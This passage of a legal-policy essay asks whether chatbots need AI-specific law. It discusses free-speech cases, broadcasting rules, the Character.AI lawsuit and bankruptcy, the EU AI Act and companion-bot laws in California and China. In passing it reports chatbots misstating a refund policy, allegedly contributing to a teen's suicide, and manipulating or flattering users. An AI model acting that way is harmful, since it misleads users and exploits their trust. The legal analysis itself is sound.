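The parity objection succeeded most clearly in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had banned the sale of violent video games to children and argued that games were special because the player takes part. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that readers had been making choices that determined the plots of books since at least 1969, and listed earlier scares over cheap novels, films, radio dramas and comics. California's main expert had admitted that games affected children about as much as television violence did,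 and that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons. California hadn't restricted cartoons, and the Court counted that against the law.

Justice Samuel Alito agreed that the law should be struck down, because it was too vague, but thought Scalia had been too quick to treat video games like books. He wrote that playing a realistic game might be unlike any earlier experience and that judges should be slow to assume otherwise. Scalia's list of scares, like any history of false alarms, can't show what games do. But the Constitution puts the burden of proof on the government, and California lacked evidence that games differ from older media. A state defending a rule on persuasive chatbots would have a stronger case, since experiments have found that models persuade people more in conversation than with a short message.

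*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that limited how social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but most of the justices agreed that a company exercises editorial judgement when it selects posts for a feed, much as the *Herald* did. They did not decide whether this also applies to an algorithm that only responds to what users do. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether anyone makes an expressive choice when a company hands such decisions to a language model.

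If Barrett's question is applied to chatbots, First Amendment protection for a slant depends partly on whether someone chose it. When Elon Musk has Grok's answers changed to suit his opinions, he is making an expressive choice, which the amendment probably protects. A slant that nobody chose would have a weaker claim to protection, although it could influence users just as much.

### Broadcasting in Europe

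European lawmakers have been more willing to accept that broadcasting is more powerful than print. British law requires licensed broadcasters to present news with due impartiality and bans political advertising on television and radio, while newspapers may be as partisan as they like. Germany's Constitutional Court has long cited broadcasting's wide reach, immediacy and power of suggestion to justify special rules for it.

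An animal rights group challenged Britain's ban on broadcast political advertising after being unable to show a television advertisement about the treatment of primates. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight. The majority relied on the "immediate and powerful effect" of broadcasting and thought the internet had less impact because its users choose what to look at.

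The measured effects don't support that ranking well, because a single political advertisement seems to have little effect on how people vote. A better justification for the ban is that it stops rich groups from buying most of the airtime. That reason would apply to any medium in which money buys attention, even if television has no special power over the mind.

### The law of the horse

As the internet spread, lawyers disputed whether it was legally distinctive. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the judge Frank Easterbrook argued against treating cyberspace as a separate legal subject. He compared this to teaching a course on the law of the horse, which would cover sales, kicks and prize races but miss the principles behind all these cases. He thought students would do better to learn contract law and tort law, which covers wrongful injuries, and then apply them to horses.

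Lawrence Lessig replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that software can change what an old rule achieves. A shopkeeper can usually see that a customer is a child, so a law against selling pornography to children works fairly well in a shop. Website operators in the 1990s couldn't see their visitors, so the same law would either do very little or require everybody to prove their age. Lessig argued more broadly that software design regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms, and that whoever writes the software controls that design. System prompts and post-training are examples of this control in AI.

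In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015), Ryan Calo calls a technology exceptional if its widespread use requires systematic changes to the law or legal institutions to restore an existing balance of values, or to replace it where necessary. Aircraft seem to meet this test. Landowners had traditionally owned the air above their fields without limit, and if courts had kept to that rule, every flight would have been a series of trespasses.

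Like Moor's policy vacuums, Calo's test doesn't require anything new in kind. It is also fair to the parity objection, because someone has to name the old rule that no longer works. The rule against fraud is a candidate, since it usually requires a person who knew that a statement was false or didn't care. When a chatbot invents a selling point, there may be nobody at the company who fits that description.

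But other general rules may fill the gap. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay under the ordinary law on careless misstatements. One small claim doesn't settle the matter, but it suggests that judges can hold a company responsible for what its chatbot says without a new statute.

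### Character.AI in court

Megan Garcia filed the most important American case about a chatbot's influence in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had talked at length on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the service, along with its founders and Google.

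Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech organization FIRE, presents this as an argument for equal treatment, since courts had blocked similar claims against other media for decades. For example, a Kentucky mother sued the makers of the game *Dungeons & Dragons* after her son killed himself, and lost.

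In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She wrote that the company had to show that its chatbot resembled video games or social media, which the First Amendment covers, in ways that made its output expressive. Citing Barrett's question from *Moody*, she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech.

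On liability, Conway treated the app much like any other product. Courts don't usually count ideas or words as products, so the claims could go ahead only so far as they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check ages or give users a way to report problems. One precedent involved a driver allegedly distracted by the Lyft app. The ruling thus left open the possibility that AI is distinctive as speech, but applied a general rule about defective goods.

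Goldman disputes both points in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, arguing that words strung together are speech by definition and that the only real question is who is speaking. Goldman also thinks design can't be separated from content, because nobody can describe the app's defects without describing what it does. This objection is strong when the alleged defect is that characters seem human, since a character's manner consists almost entirely of its words. It is weaker for a missing age check, which has nothing to do with what any character says. Goldman argued that the Constitution forbids mandatory age checks online, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

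The courts never resolved the dispute. The parties told the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in January that they had settled, according to its 2026 order. Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits* that the plaintiffs permanently dropped the case on 15 October, and that by late that month no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury. Conway's ruling shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge. Like the clinical reports of delusion, the case does not establish how much the chatbot contributed.

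State governments have mostly turned to existing law. On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, and many of their claims repeat ones that states had brought against Meta and settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Moen describes the state suits against OpenAI as consumer-protection cases and says no court had ruled on any of them. The states' lawyers evidently think a chatbot is similar enough to a social network for the same claims to work.

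Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the same month, and its chat records became an asset for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that 42 attorneys general tried to stop the sale. The News International (2026), in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, reports that a buyer then won the auction with a bid of $24.7 million for the app, its models and 21 million user accounts, with a court hearing still to come in December. Character.AI's users had confided in a company that owed money to creditors. Priests, doctors and lawyers also hear secrets, but their duties of confidentiality continue after they retire.

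### Manipulation in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. Both bans have applied since February 2025. Companies that break them risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

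Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies only to AI, but most of its content is old. European law banned subliminal advertising on television in 1989. The article's wording about informed decisions closely follows a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which applies to market traders as well as websites. The main addition is that Article 5 also covers manipulation by AI when nobody is selling anything.

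Its requirement of significant harm leaves out most of the influence that researchers have measured. A writing assistant that covertly shifted its users' views on standardized testing would probably not break the rule, because a changed opinion about testing is not a harmful decision. The same goes for a history summary that leans slightly left.

### Companion chatbots in California and China

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, and exempts customer service bots and most video game characters. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours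 that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Users injured by a violation can sue the operator.

This law treats AI as distinctive, since it requires chatbots to remind users every three hours that they aren't human, and no state requires a similar reminder in novels. But it regulates the chatbot's relationship with the user rather than the opinions it expresses, which should make the law easier to defend under the First Amendment. An older Californian law, in force since 2019, deals more directly with belief. It bans using a bot to influence a vote while deceiving people about its being a bot.

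China's rules on human-like AI go much further. Five government bodies published them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) describes them as the country's first dedicated rules for such services. Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and step in when someone shows signs of dependence or extreme distress. 香港中通社's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) reports that providers may not aim to control users' psychology or replace social contact. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, adds that the rules forbid excessive flattery and emotionally manipulating users into unreasonable decisions.

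A ban on flattery has no obvious counterpart in the law of newspapers or television, but there is fairly good evidence of the problem it addresses. Companies seem to have taken the rules seriously. ByteDance and Alibaba moved to switch off customized characters before the rules took effect, according to *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026). Some users will have lost a harmless companion they valued.

The first item on the list of prohibited content, however, is anything that endangers national security or the nation's honour, or incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The government is therefore controlling what chatbots may tell users about politics as well as protecting users from emotional manipulation. The rules exempt services such as question answering and study help if they involve no lasting emotional interaction. But rules from 2023 already require all public generative AI services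 in China to uphold "core socialist values", much as the government requires of politics textbooks.

### A rule for AI or a rule for the feature

A legislature worried about some feature of AI can write a rule for AI alone or for anything with that feature. The history of broadcasting shows the risk of defining a rule by the medium. American broadcasters' duty to air both sides of an issue rested on the scarcity of frequencies, and the Federal Communications Commission dropped it in 1987. Had the duty survived, it would probably not have applied to Fox News, which reached viewers by cable. A rule that names AI could become outdated in the same way, or a company could avoid it by paying people to do what the rule bars software from doing. Agencies already hire workers to chat with lonely subscribers while posing as the person in an account's photographs.

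In the United States, *Brown* also gives states a legal reason to name the feature they are targeting. A court will ask why a state restricted chatbots but not other media with the same effect, and naming the feature gives the state a better answer.

But a general rule can cover too much. A law against excessive flattery by anyone would apply to everyday compliments between people. Governments can accept such a ban for chatbots because it doesn't limit any person's freedom to flatter, although users may lose something they like. Some duties also make sense only for software. A law can require a company to keep every version of its system prompt for inspectors, but nobody could demand a complete record of what an editor told the staff.

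Confidentiality is a good candidate for a rule about the feature. Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) proposed that companies that collect sensitive information from people who trust them should owe those people duties of loyalty and care, as doctors and lawyers do. Balkin was writing about online services in general, before modern chatbots existed, but his proposal would have covered the records that Character Technologies sold. Hidden sponsorship is another good candidate, because advertisers already have to disclose paid endorsements in most media, and a chatbot that recommends a restaurant for money raises the same problem.

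Default slant is much harder to regulate under either approach, because somebody has to define neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only truthful and ideologically neutral language models. The order covers only government purchases, and the administration that judges neutrality has its own political opinions. British broadcasters must follow a similar rule, but an independent regulator enforces it, usually after viewers complain about a programme that everyone could watch. To do the same for chatbots, a regulator would first need a way to see their answers.
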